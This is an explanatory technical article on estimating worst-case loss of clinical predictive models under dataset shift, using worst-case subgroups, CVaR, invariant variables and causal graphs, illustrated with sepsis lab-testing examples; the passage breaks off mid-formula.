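# Bounding a predictive model's loss under dataset shift with worst-case subgroups and invariant variables

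## What does it mean to bound a model's performance under dataset shift?

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and hospitals can use a predictive model to flag patients who have it. The model takes vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details from a patient's record and returns a diagnosis or a probability. Suppose one hospital builds such a model and finds that it works well on several thousand of its own past patients. A second hospital wants to use it. Its patients are much like the first hospital's, but its clinicians order laboratory tests differently. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, describe such a pair of hospitals, where clinicians ordered a test for 11% of patients at one and 23% at the other.

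That difference can hurt the model's performance even if every test result is accurate. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) point out in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* that the decision to order a test itself predicts disease. A model trained where clinicians test only the patients who worry them will tend to give tested patients a higher sepsis score. Where clinicians test widely, a test order is weaker evidence of sepsis, so the same score is too high.

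Unlike the average test score, worst-case subgroup evaluation of the first hospital's test data gives some indication of how large the model's errors could be at the second, before anyone has collected data there. The method searches the first hospital's data for the subgroup on which the model does worst, under rules about how large the subgroup must be and in which respects it may differ from the whole. If the model does tolerably well on that subgroup, it should do tolerably well at any hospital that differs from the first only in those respects, and by no more than the subgroup does.

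### Loss and the test distribution

A loss measures how wrong a single prediction was. The simplest loss is 0 for a correct diagnosis and 1 for a wrong one. Another common loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true outcome. If a patient has sepsis and the model gave sepsis a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. If the model gave it a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.30.

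The expected loss is the average of this number over a whole population of cases,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(Y, M(X))],$$

where $X$ stands for the patient's features, $Y$ for the true outcome, $M(X)$ for the model's prediction, $\ell$ for the loss and $P$ for the distribution that the cases come from. If $P$ is the distribution behind the test set, it is the test distribution. Nobody observes $P$ directly. Evaluators average the loss over the cases they have, and with enough cases that average lies close to the expected loss. (With the 0-or-1 loss, the expected loss is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus it.)

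Dataset shift means that the model is applied to cases from a different distribution $Q$. The model stays the same, but its expected loss may change because the population has changed. Cross-validation and the bootstrap, the usual tools for checking a test score, don't help because both assume that new cases come from $P$.

### Three clinical kinds of shift

Thams and colleagues ask how a model trained at one hospital would perform if different patients came, if the disease became more or less common, or if doctors changed how they treat it. These questions match three kinds of shift fairly closely.

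Under covariate shift, the distribution of the features changes, but the distribution of the outcome given the features stays the same. For example, a hospital that opens a geriatric ward sees more older patients, but a 75-year-old with a given temperature, blood pressure and history is as likely to have sepsis as before.

In label shift, which *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (2018) lists as target shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, but the distribution of the features given the outcome stays the same. For example, sepsis might become more frequent in a bad influenza season while septic patients still show the same signs.

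The hospital with different testing habits is an example of a narrower shift, in one conditional distribution. The distribution of test orders given a patient's age and history changes, but the distribution of ages and histories doesn't. Covariate shift, with the order as one more feature, is a poor description of this change for two reasons. First, as Thams and colleagues note, its assumption fails, because once clinicians test more freely, a tested patient of a given age is less likely to be ill than before. Second, it allows the distributions of all the other features to change too. When Subbaswamy and colleagues allowed all the features of a real diagnostic model to shift, the worst-case group had a very different age distribution from the hospital's own, which didn't happen when they allowed only test ordering to shift.

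### A subgroup as a reweighting of the data

An evaluator who has only the first hospital's records can estimate the model's loss at a different hospital by reweighting the patients. If 11 of 100 patients had the test, the evaluator can imitate a hospital that tests 23% by giving each tested patient a weight of 23/11, about 2.09, and each untested patient a weight of 77/89, about 0.87. The weights average one, and the weighted average of the losses estimates the loss at a hospital that tests a larger share of its patients but has the same mix of people within the tested and untested groups. If tested patients are older or sicker than the rest, however, this weighting makes the whole population older or sicker too. To change the testing rate without changing the patient population in this way, the evaluator has to calculate the weights separately among patients of the same age and disease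 status, so that each such group keeps its share of the total.

Picking out a subgroup is also a form of reweighting. If the subgroup makes up a share α of the data, each member gets a weight of 1/α and everyone else gets zero. At α = 0.2, each member counts five times. Membership can also be partial. A selection rule $h$ assigns each case a number between 0 and 1, with an average of α, and the case gets the weight $h/\alpha$. Since $h$ never exceeds 1, no weight exceeds 1/α. Conversely, any set of weights that average one and never exceed 1/α becomes a valid selection rule when multiplied by α. Subgroups of share α therefore correspond one to one with reweightings capped at 1/α.

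Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, reach the cap from another direction. They write the population as a mixture,

$$P = \alpha Q_0 + (1-\alpha) Q_1,$$

with $Q_0$ the subgroup and $Q_1$ everyone else. The second term cannot be negative, so $Q_0$ can be at most 1/α times as dense as $P$ anywhere.

In the testing example, the largest weight was 2.09, and 1/2.09 is about 0.48. An evaluator who finds the worst subgroup containing 48% of the patients therefore covers this simple version of the increase from 11% to 23%, along with many other changes of similar size. Weights computed within groups of similar patients can be larger in some groups, and covering those would require a smaller subgroup.

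### Quantiles and CVaR on ten losses

Suppose the model's losses on ten patients are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.3. Their average is 0.5.

The 0.8-quantile of such a list is the smallest value with at least 80% of the losses at or below it, here 0.9. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from portfolio management, is the average of the worst fraction α of the losses. At α = 0.2, it is the average of 1.0 and 1.3, or 1.15. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (2026) describes CVaR both as the average over the upper tail and as the largest average an adversary can reach by reweighting the losses, with each weight capped at 1/α.

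| Share α | Largest weight 1/α | (1−α)-quantile | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.82 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.9 | 1.10 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.9 | 1.15 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.30 |

The row for α = 0.25 shows why partial membership is useful. A quarter of ten patients is 2.5, so the two worst patients get the full weight of 4 each, and the third-worst gets the remaining 2 of the 10 units of weight. The result is (4 × 1.3 + 4 × 1.0 + 2 × 0.9)/10 = 1.10.

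In these figures, the adversary picks patients one by one after seeing the model's loss on each. That is usually too harsh, because a large loss is partly chance, and no hospital will consist entirely of patients whose losses happened to be high. Duchi and colleagues distinguish high observed loss, which can be random noise, from high expected loss, and they let the adversary choose only by the patients' characteristics. Suppose that five of the ten patients had the test, with losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3. Their average loss is 0.62, and the average for the other five is 0.38. If the adversary can see only whether a patient had the test, its best choice is to take tested patients, and the worst loss at α = 0.2 falls from 1.15 to 0.62.

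### What the bound promises

The general form, as Thams and colleagues write it, is

$$\sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Y, M(X))].$$

Here $\mathcal{Q}$ is the shift set, the set of future distributions the evaluator is willing to consider. The supremum is the highest expected loss over these distributions, or the value the losses approach if there is no highest one. The bound holds for every distribution in the set, so the evaluator doesn't have to know which one will occur or how probable each one is.

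The bound is an upper limit on the model's loss, so it is a poor forecast. The loss at a new hospital in the shift set may well be much lower than the bound, and may even be lower than at the first hospital. The bound also means little without a description of the set. In the lab-testing example of Thams and colleagues, if testing rates may change without limit, the worst case is a hospital that tests all of its healthy patients and none of its sick ones. A model might fail badly there, but we would learn little from that failure.

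The more serious condition is invariance. Reweighting changes how often each kind of patient appears but assumes that the loss within each kind stays the same. In the ten-patient example, the second hospital's laboratory might use different equipment, so that the model's average loss on tested patients there is 0.9. No mixture of 0.62 and 0.38 comes to 0.9. The bound is then wrong for that hospital, and the first hospital's data contain no sign of it. Duchi and colleagues expect such a failure in a criminal justice example, where a model predicts re-offending from the type of crime and the groups of interest are racial groups. Income and location affect re-offending and differ between the groups but are missing from the data, so the same type of crime probably carries a different risk in each group.

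Weights also cannot add cases that the data lack. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn against using emergency-department records to evaluate a model for intensive care, because some events in intensive care cannot happen in an emergency department.

### A second data set, or a list of groups

The more familiar way to check for dataset shift is to test the model on data from another place. For that place, the test is better evidence than any bound because it needs no invariance assumption. But it covers only one other distribution, and if nobody knows how the two data sets differ, a good score on the second permits few conclusions about a third. Collecting data sets that differ in planned ways is expensive and sometimes not an option. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of loan approvals, where a lender cannot ethically force customers to change their spending habits.

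An evaluator who already knows the target population can estimate the model's loss there before deployment. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) presents an estimator that corrects both for covariate shift and for outcomes that past decisions left unrecorded. On eICU, a database of electronic health records, it tracked the true loss in the target population more closely than methods that correct for only one of the two problems. A hospital that knows where it will use a model should want this estimate rather than a worst-case bound, which is meant for cases where the target population is not yet known.

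Another common check scores the model separately on groups chosen in advance. *ProME* (2026), for instance, uses worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group in a finite list does worst. This too is a bound of a kind. If future populations only mix the listed groups in new proportions, and each group stays the same internally, the loss can't exceed that of the worst group. The trouble is with the list. Imagine equal numbers of younger and older patients from two racial groups, A and B, with these error rates:

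| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | 5% | 25% |
| Older | 25% | 5% |

Separate audits by age and by race find the same 15% error rate for young patients, old patients, race A and race B. Yet the error rate is 25% for half of the patients, and a search for the worst 50% by age and race together would find exactly that half.

The numbers in that table are made up, but real data contain similar patterns. Jeong and Namkoong (2020), in *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations*, studied how enrolment in Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, affected visits to the doctor. Among Hispanic US citizens, the estimated effect changed sign depending on whether they had a professional degree. An auditor could check every intersection of attributes, but this soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 cells, so a test set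 of 10,000 patients has fewer than ten per cell on average. Continuous attributes such as age and blood pressure have no natural cells. Sometimes the attribute isn't recorded. Duchi and colleagues observe, for example, that American lenders generally may not ask applicants about race. A worst-case subgroup can still cover an unrecorded group, provided that the group's losses differ from everyone else's only because its recorded characteristics differ.

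### Where the method comes from

Duchi and colleagues proposed training models to minimize their worst-case loss over subgroups, and Jeong and Namkoong applied the idea to the effects of medical and social programmes. Two 2021 papers then adapted it to test models that were already trained. Subbaswamy and colleagues published theirs at AISTATS, and Li, Namkoong and Xia presented *Evaluating model performance under worst-case subpopulations* at NeurIPS. *Mathematics of Operations Research* later published an extended version of Li, Namkoong and Xia's paper under the same title.

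Subbaswamy and colleagues let the user hold the distribution of some variables fixed while the conditional distribution of others given those variables shifts. Li and colleagues instead choose a set of core attributes and let the whole distribution of those attributes shift. They also give error guarantees for finite samples, which can stay useful when the attributes are as complex as images, while Subbaswamy and colleagues offer a guarantee only for large samples.

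## Which variables are held fixed, and what does that assume?

To let test ordering change while the patient population stays the same, Subbaswamy and colleagues sort all the variables in the test data, including the outcome, into three groups. The invariant variables, $Z$, keep their distribution. The shifting variables, $W$, may have a new distribution given $Z$. All the others are the remaining variables, $V$. (Subbaswamy and colleagues call $Z$ immutable and $W$ mutable. Li, Namkoong and Xia use the letter $Z$ for the variables that shift, so anyone moving between the two papers has to translate.)

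The chain rule of probability splits the test distribution into three factors:

$$P(V, W, Z) = P(V \mid W, Z)\,P(W \mid Z)\,P(Z).$$

This works for any variables, however one sorts them. It resembles a recipe for generating a patient: draw the age and disease status, then draw whether a clinician orders the test, then draw everything else. A shift replaces only the middle step:

$$Q(V, W, Z) = P(V \mid W, Z)\,Q(W \mid Z)\,P(Z).$$

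If we divide $Q$ by $P$, two of the factors cancel, so each patient's weight is $Q(W \mid Z)/P(W \mid Z)$, which depends only on that patient's $W$ and $Z$. The conditional loss $\mu(W,Z)$ is the model's expected loss given $W$ and $Z$. The expected loss after the shift is the average of $\mu(W,Z)$ under the new frequencies of $W$ given $Z$.

In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 patients at the first hospital have sepsis. Its clinicians test 65% of the septic patients and 5% of the others, or 11% overall. At a second hospital with the same sepsis rate, clinicians test 95% of the septic patients and 15% of the others, or 23% overall. Here $Z$ is disease status and $W$ is the test order.

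| Group | Patients | Model's error rate | Weight | Patients after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Septic, tested | 65 | 10% | 1.46 | 95 |
| Septic, untested | 35 | 60% | 0.14 | 5 |
| Not septic, tested | 45 | 30% | 3.00 | 135 |
| Not septic, untested | 855 | 2% | 0.89 | 765 |

The number of septic patients is still 100, and the error rate within each row is unchanged. But the overall error rate rises from 5.8% to 6.8% because more patients are now in the row for healthy people with a test. The largest weight is 3, so a worst-case search would cover this change at a subgroup share α of one third.

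### Two separate assumptions

The shift leaves both $P(Z)$ and $P(V \mid W, Z)$ alone, but for different reasons.

Holding $P(Z)$ fixed mostly narrows the question. In the example, it means assuming that 10% of the second hospital's patients have sepsis. If 15% do, the bound leaves out the effect of that difference. The evaluator can often learn of such a difference in advance, since a hospital usually knows its patients' ages and roughly how much sepsis it treats. An evaluator who expects one of these variables to differ can move it from $Z$ to $W$.

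Holding $P(V \mid W, Z)$ fixed is an assumption about the world, and it is much harder to check. It implies that all four error rates in the table are the same at the second hospital. The calculation only needs the conditional loss to stay the same, so the distribution of $V$ could change in ways that don't affect the average loss. Checking the assumption directly would require patient records with outcomes from the second hospital, and an evaluator who had those could measure the model's loss there.

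This assumption could fail if the two hospitals test different mixes of severe and mild cases. Suppose that 50 of the 100 septic patients are severely ill and 50 are mildly ill. The first hospital tests all of the severe cases and 15 of the mild ones. The model's error rate is 4% on the tested severe cases and 30% on the tested mild ones, or 10% overall, as in the table. The second hospital tests all 50 severe cases and 45 of the mild ones. Its tested septic patients are milder on average, and the model's error rate on them is 16.3%. Reweighting by disease status alone still gives 10%. If the records include severity, the evaluator can add it to $Z$, and reweighting then gives the correct 16.3%.

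A change in how data are recorded can break the same assumption. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts which users of a music-streaming service will cancel their subscriptions. They simulated two causes of a fall in recorded activity. In one, the new data contained more users who really were less active. In the other, a failed database join set activity to zero for a random half of users. They then reweighted older, labelled data to match the new feature values and estimated the model's F1-score, which combines missed cancellations and false alarms.

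When behaviour had really changed, the estimate was off by 0.01 on average. When the join had failed, it was off by 0.16, worse than the 0.09 error from assuming that the score hadn't changed. Users who are truly inactive often cancel, but most of the users with a false zero were still listening. The relationship between recorded activity and cancelling had changed, so reweighting by recorded activity gave a wrong estimate. Leest and colleagues point out that it's impossible to tell from the feature data alone which of the two changes has happened. This experiment estimated performance on a known new batch of data, not a worst case, but a worst-case search uses weights in the same way and would go wrong for the same reason.

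### Covariate shift, label shift and changes in policy

Different choices of $W$ and $Z$ produce the familiar kinds of shift.

| Kind of shift | $W$ | $Z$ | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | All features | None | The risk of the outcome given the features |
| Label shift | The outcome | None | The features of patients with a given outcome |
| New patient population | Demographics and medical history | None | Everything else about patients with a given background, including their care |
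| New ordering policy | The test order | Demographics and disease status | Test results, vital signs and other features, given the order, demographics and disease status |

When $Z$ is empty, there is no $P(Z)$ to preserve, so the only assumption is that $P(V \mid W)$ stays the same. Subbaswamy and colleagues list covariate shift as a special case of their framework, and we get label shift if we put the outcome in $W$ instead.

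The evaluator could also put every variable in $W$, which requires nothing to stay the same, but the result is rarely informative. Thams and colleagues give the example of a classifier with 80% accuracy. If the adversary can pick any fifth of the cases, it can pick exactly those the classifier got wrong, so the worst-case error rate is 100% for every classifier with that accuracy. The evaluator therefore usually needs invariance assumptions to get an informative worst case, and has to choose them with some care.

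In the ordering example, the outcome belongs to $Z$. The model cannot use the outcome as an input, because it has to predict it, but the selection rule can, because the evaluator is working with past patients and knows which of them had sepsis. At the first hospital, 59% of tested patients and 3.9% of untested patients have sepsis. If the evaluator puts disease status among the remaining variables, the shift preserves those two percentages. Raising the testing rate to 23% then raises the share of patients with sepsis from 10% to 16.6%, which is wrong because ordering blood tests does not cause sepsis. With disease status in $Z$, the share stays at 10%, and the share of tested patients who have sepsis falls from 59% to 41%.

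### Causal graphs and Proposition 2

A causal graph helps an evaluator tell which variables belong in $Z$. It has one node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. A variable's parents are its direct causes. Its descendants are the variables it affects, directly or through others, and all the rest are its non-descendants. In the laboratory example of Thams and colleagues, age affects disease, age and disease affect whether a clinician orders the test, and the order and the disease affect the recorded result. The parents of the test order are age and disease, and its only descendant is the result.

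A structural causal model adds a function for each variable that computes its value from its parents and random noise. An intervention replaces one of these functions and leaves the others unchanged. For example, if a hospital tells its clinicians to order the test more freely, the function for the test order changes, but the disease still produces the same results in patients who are tested.

Proposition 2 in Subbaswamy and colleagues' paper connects such interventions with the three-way split for a single shifting variable $W$ in a graph without hidden common causes. If $Z$ contains all the non-descendants of $W$, a shift in $P(W \mid Z)$ can be read as a change in the policy that determines $W$.

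The proof starts with the new policy, which changes the distribution of $W$ given its parents. By the local Markov property, once we know a variable's parents, its other non-descendants carry no further information about it. The distribution of $W$ given its parents is therefore the same as its distribution given all its non-descendants, $Z$, so the new policy shifts $P(W \mid Z)$. The policy cannot change $P(Z)$, because $W$ does not affect anything in $Z$. The variables in $V$ are descendants of $W$, and the functions that produce them are unchanged, so $P(V \mid W, Z)$ also stays the same.

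This argument assumes that the new policy uses the same inputs as the old one, but the selection rule in a worst-case search can depend on anything in $Z$. Thams and colleagues cover this case in an appendix, where a new policy may depend on additional variables as long as the new arrows don't create a cycle. Suppose that clinicians at the first hospital ignore a patient's insurance. If insurance is in $Z$, the worst case may be a hospital where insurance decides who gets the test. That policy is possible but perhaps far-fetched, and the evaluator can rule it out by leaving insurance in $V$. The causal interpretation still holds, because the parents of $W$ are enough for it when there are no hidden common causes, but the choice affects the size of the worst-case loss.

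$Z$ should not include descendants of $W$. For example, if the evaluator holds the recorded test results fixed, the testing rate cannot change, because a patient has a result only if someone ordered the test. The search would then find no shift, and the model would look stable.

Leaving a cause out of $Z$ is a subtler mistake. In their sepsis study, Subbaswamy and colleagues put demographics and disease status in $Z$ and left vital signs among the remaining variables. But clinicians may well order a test because a patient has a fever. If they do, and the second hospital tests more patients without fevers, its tested patients will have different vital signs from the first hospital's, even at the same age and disease status. Under a strict causal reading, $Z$ would have to include vital signs too.

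The three-way split is also a poor fit when two policies or populations change at once. Suppose the age distribution and the ordering policy both differ at the second hospital, while the risk of disease at each age is the same. Thams and colleagues can model this directly, because they allow several factors to shift separately. With only one shifting factor, the evaluator would have to put age, disease and the test order together in $W$. That covers the change, but it also lets the risk of disease at each age vary, so the bound will usually be more pessimistic than necessary.

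### Hidden common causes and Proposition 3

Hospital records leave out many things that affect care. Suppose that on crowded days, triage nurses assign patients a lower urgency category and doctors order fewer tests, but nobody records how crowded the department is. Crowding is then a hidden common cause of the triage category and the test order. An acyclic directed mixed graph represents such a cause with a double-headed arrow between the two variables.

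Proposition 3 of Subbaswamy and colleagues deals with these graphs. It replaces the non-descendants of $W$ with its Markov blanket. To find the blanket, start at $W$ and collect every variable that double-headed arrows connect to it, directly or in a chain. This set, including $W$ itself, is the district of $W$. The blanket consists of the other variables in the district and the parents of everything in the district:

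$$\mathrm{mb}(W) = \mathrm{pa}(\mathrm{dis}(W)) \cup (\mathrm{dis}(W) \setminus \{W\}).$$

In the crowding example, the blanket contains the triage category, along with age and disease, which directly affect the test order. It also contains any other parents of the triage category, such as whether the patient came by ambulance. The evaluator has to include ambulance arrival in $Z$ even if doctors ignore it when they order tests, because among patients in the same triage category it is evidence about crowding, the hidden cause. A patient who came by ambulance and still got a low urgency category probably came on a crowded day, and so is less likely to get a test.

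The proof is similar to the previous one but uses a version of the local Markov property for mixed graphs, which Subbaswamy and colleagues take from *Nested Markov Properties for Acyclic Directed Mixed Graphs* (Richardson, Evans and colleagues, 2017). Richardson and colleagues call $W$ fixable if no descendant of $W$ is in the same district as $W$, a condition that Proposition 3 leaves unstated. They show that a fixable $W$ is independent of all its other non-descendants given its Markov blanket. They then remove the old mechanism for $W$ by dividing the joint distribution by $P(W \mid \mathrm{mb}(W))$. Multiplying the result by a new $Q(W \mid \mathrm{mb}(W))$ gives the reweighting from the start of this section.

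The condition matters in the severity example if severity affects both the test order and the test result but nobody records it. The graph then has both a double-headed arrow between the order and the result and an ordinary arrow from the order to the result. The result is a descendant of the order and also part of its Markov blanket. If the evaluator follows the formula and puts the result in $Z$, the testing rate cannot change. If the evaluator leaves it out, the shift doesn't account for newly tested patients being milder cases. No choice among the recorded variables solves the problem. Subbaswamy and colleagues do say, less formally, that $Z$ must contain enough variables to adjust for confounding between $W$ and its descendants, but the records here don't contain enough.

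### When changing test orders changes patients' ages

An evaluator without a causal graph can still split the data into three factors and shift the middle one. Thams and colleagues show what can go wrong. Using $Y$ for disease, $O$ for the test order, $L$ for the test result and $A$ for age, they factor the distribution as

$$P(Y)\,P(O \mid Y)\,P(L, A \mid O, Y)$$

and change only $P(O \mid Y)$. This is correct as algebra, but age is now among the remaining variables, so the shift preserves the age distribution of tested patients and that of untested patients.

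Suppose 300 of the 900 patients without sepsis are over 65. Clinicians test 30 of these 300 and 15 of the 600 younger patients, so two thirds of the tested patients are over 65. If the policy shifts so that every patient without sepsis gets the test, two thirds of all 900 must now be over 65, up from one third, because the age distribution of tested patients is held fixed, even though no real change in test ordering could change the patients' ages.

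An evaluator can still estimate the worst-case loss over such shifts, and the estimate may be useful if the hospitals in question differ in both respects, but it doesn't describe a change in ordering policy. With age in $Z$, the evaluator shifts $P(O \mid A, Y)$ instead, and the group keeps its 300 older patients. Whether $P(O \mid Y)$ is the right factor to shift therefore depends on what besides disease affects the order. In a simpler simulation by Thams and colleagues, disease is the only cause of the order, so shifting $P(O \mid Y)$ does represent a change in policy.

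### Cases that the data don't contain

Even a sound choice of $Z$ cannot make up for missing cases, such as the intensive-care events that emergency-department records lack. Subbaswamy and colleagues formally assume that anything with zero probability under $P$ also has zero probability under the shifted distribution.

The parametric shifts of Thams and colleagues have the same limit. They change a testing rate by adding a number to its log-odds, which leaves a rate of zero at zero. They also never remove a kind of case entirely, whereas a worst-case subgroup can give it a weight of zero. Some other methods allow cases outside the data, such as the shift sets based on Wasserstein distance that Subbaswamy and colleagues mention. This distance measures how far data points must move to turn one distribution into another. These sets are harder to compute with, and they often require restrictions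 on the loss function or on how that movement is measured.

Cases that are merely rare cause a milder version of the problem. If clinicians test 1% of the patients in some group, a search at α = 0.2 can raise that rate to at most 5%, because it caps the weights at 5.

The limit also applies within each group that $Z$ defines, where it is easier to overlook. In the severity example, the first hospital tested all 50 of its severely ill septic patients, so its data contain no untested ones. The second hospital might not test some of its own, and the model might do badly on those patients. Since each group must keep its share of the total and the test order doesn't vary within this group, every patient in it keeps a weight of exactly one. The group contributes its ordinary average loss to the worst case, and nothing in the output indicates a problem.

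If a hospital's protocol determined every test order from age and disease status, this would happen in every group. The worst-case loss would equal the ordinary loss at any subgroup share, and a fragile model would look as stable as a sound one. Counting the tested and untested patients in each group before the search would reveal the missing variation.

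## How is the worst-performing subgroup defined and calculated?

Once an evaluator has chosen $W$ and $Z$, finding the worst subgroup is an optimization problem. The selection rule $h$ now depends only on $W$ and $Z$, so its value is the fraction of each kind of patient who join the subgroup. Subbaswamy and colleagues define the worst-case loss as the highest average loss that such a rule can reach:

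$$R_\alpha = \sup_{h}\ \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P[h(W,Z)\,\mu(W,Z)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0 \le h \le 1,\quad \mathbb{E}_P[h(W,Z)\mid Z]=\alpha.$$

This is the expectation form. The last condition requires the rule to take the same fraction α from every group that $Z$ defines. If $Z$ is disease status and α is 0.5, the subgroup contains half of the sick patients and half of the healthy ones. The paper's main text uses 1−α for the subgroup share, so anyone comparing formulas has to swap α and 1−α.

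Each group has its own quota, so the choice of patients in one group doesn't restrict the choice in another. The evaluator can therefore find the worst fraction α within each group separately, then average the results, weighted by the original group sizes. This makes $R_\alpha$ the average over $Z$ of the CVaR of the conditional loss within each group.

### An example with four kinds of patient

Suppose 20% of the patients in a test set have a disease, and clinicians order a test for 10% of the healthy patients and 60% of the sick ones. The evaluator holds disease status fixed, lets test ordering shift, and sets α to 0.5.

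| Group | Share of patients | Conditional loss μ | Fraction selected h | Weight h/α | Share after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, untested | 72% | 0.05 | 4/9 | 0.89 | 64% |
| Healthy, tested | 8% | 0.40 | 1 | 2.00 | 16% |
| Sick, untested | 8% | 0.70 | 1 | 2.00 | 16% |
| Sick, tested | 12% | 0.20 | 1/6 | 0.33 | 4% |

The mean loss over all patients is 0.148. Among the healthy, tested patients have the higher loss, so the worst subgroup includes all of them. They make up 10% of the healthy, and untested patients fill the other 40 percentage points of the 50% quota. The average loss of this half is (0.1 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.05)/0.5 = 0.12. Among the sick, untested patients have the higher loss, so the subgroup includes all of them. They make up 40% of the sick, and tested patients fill the remaining 10 points. The average loss here is (0.4 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.20)/0.5 = 0.60. The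 worst-case loss is therefore 0.8 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.216.

The reweighted data describe a worst-case hospital that tests 20% of its healthy patients and 20% of its sick ones, so a test order there carries no information about disease. At the original hospital, 60% of tested patients are sick. Comparing the hospitals' overall testing rates would not reveal this difference, because both are 20%.

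The search stops at these rates because no weight can exceed 2. The testing rate among healthy patients can at most double, from 10% to 20%. Among sick patients, the untested share can at most double, from 40% to 80%, so the testing rate can't fall below 20%. The loss rises as clinicians test more healthy patients and fewer sick ones, so it is highest when both testing rates reach their 20% limits.

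### From selection rules to thresholds

With four kinds of patient, the best rule is easy to find by hand, but if $W$ contains several continuous measurements, there are infinitely many values of $h$ to choose. Lagrangian duality, a standard technique for constrained optimization, replaces the choice of these values with a search for thresholds that depend only on $Z$.

The first step is to move the quotas into the objective. There is one quota for each value of $Z$, so the Lagrange multiplier is a function $\eta(Z)$. With a convenient scaling, the Lagrangian is

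$$\mathcal{L}(h,\eta)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}_P[h\,\mu]+\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\eta(Z)\left(1-\frac{h}{\alpha}\right)\right].$$

For a rule that meets every quota, the second term is zero whatever η is, because $h$ averages α within each group. For such rules, the Lagrangian equals the average loss in the subgroup. Now collect the terms that contain $h$:

$$\mathcal{L}(h,\eta)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}_P[h\,(\mu-\eta(Z))]+\mathbb{E}_P[\eta(Z)].$$

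Next, ignore the quotas and maximize over all rules between 0 and 1. This can be done separately for each kind of patient. If μ exceeds η, the best value of $h$ is 1. If μ is below η, it is 0. Either way, the contribution is $(\mu-\eta)_+$, which means μ−η if that is positive and zero otherwise. The maximum is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\frac{1}{\alpha}(\mu(W,Z)-\eta(Z))_+ +\eta(Z)\right].$$

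This number is never below $R_\alpha$, since the rules that meet the quotas are among those in the maximization. Every threshold function thus gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and the tightest of these bounds is the quantile form:

$$R_\alpha=\min_{\eta}\ \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\frac{1}{\alpha}(\mu(W,Z)-\eta(Z))_+ +\eta(Z)\right].$$

So far the argument shows only that the left side can't exceed the right. Subbaswamy and colleagues complete it by noting that the original problem is a linear program, for which strong duality makes the two sides equal. With infinitely many variables, strong duality needs extra conditions, but it's possible to avoid the issue by constructing a rule that reaches the bound. For each value $z$ of $Z$, choose the threshold so that

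$$P(\mu>\eta(z)\mid Z=z)\ \le\ \alpha\ \le\ P(\mu\ge\eta(z)\mid Z=z).$$

A rule can then select every patient whose conditional loss is above the threshold, none below it, and just enough of those exactly at it to fill the quota. This rule meets the quotas. It also maximizes the Lagrangian for this η, because patients at the threshold contribute zero whether or not the rule selects them. Its average loss therefore equals the upper bound, so no other rule that meets the quotas can have a higher average loss, and no other threshold can give a lower bound. The argument requires only that the average loss be finite.

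The two inequalities mean that $\eta(z)$ is a (1−α)-quantile of the conditional loss within the group. *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) uses the same pair to define value-at-risk, the finance term for a quantile of losses, and credits Rockafellar and Uryasev with popularizing the corresponding formula for CVaR.

The slope of the objective shows more intuitively why the best threshold is a quantile. Raising η slightly within one group increases the second term by that amount and reduces the first by the same amount times $P(\mu>\eta\mid Z)/\alpha$. If more than a fraction α of the group lies above the threshold, the reduction is larger than the increase, so raising η lowers the objective. If less than α lies above, the threshold is too high. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong show in *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts* that if the conditional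 loss lies between 0 and a maximum $M$, the search for the threshold can be limited to the same range. They prove this for the case with no invariant variables, but the argument also applies within each group.

### The same example with thresholds

Among the healthy patients, 90% have a conditional loss of 0.05, so the 0.5-quantile is 0.05. Among the sick, 60% have a conditional loss of 0.20, so the quantile is 0.20. The quantile form gives

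$$0.8\,[2(0.1)(0.40-0.05)+0.05]+0.2\,[2(0.4)(0.70-0.20)+0.20]=0.8(0.12)+0.2(0.60)=0.216,$$

the same number as before. If the evaluator instead uses a threshold of 0.10 in both groups, the formula gives 0.268. That is still a valid upper bound, only a looser one.

Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that the search for η is exactly quantile regression, a method for predicting a quantile of some quantity rather than its mean. Rearranging the quantile form makes the connection visible:

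$$R_\alpha=\mathbb{E}_P[\mu]+\frac{1}{\alpha}\min_\eta\ \mathbb{E}_P\big[(1-\alpha)(\mu-\eta(Z))_+ + \alpha(\eta(Z)-\mu)_+\big].$$

The expression inside the minimum is the loss function of quantile regression. It measures how widely the conditional loss spreads around its quantile within each group. At α = 0.5, the second term is the average distance between each patient's conditional loss and their group's median. In the example, this is 0.068, which is the gap between the mean loss of 0.148 and the worst case of 0.216. If a model's conditional loss barely varies within the groups, the gap is small and this kind of shift can't make the model much worse, even if its mean loss is already high.

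### When disease may shift too

If $Z$ is empty, there is one quota and one threshold for the whole population, and $R_\alpha$ is the CVaR of the conditional loss. This is the quantity that Li, Namkoong and Xia study in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-Case Subpopulations*. They also write it in a third way, as an average of quantiles:

$$R_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q_{1-t}(\mu)\,dt,$$

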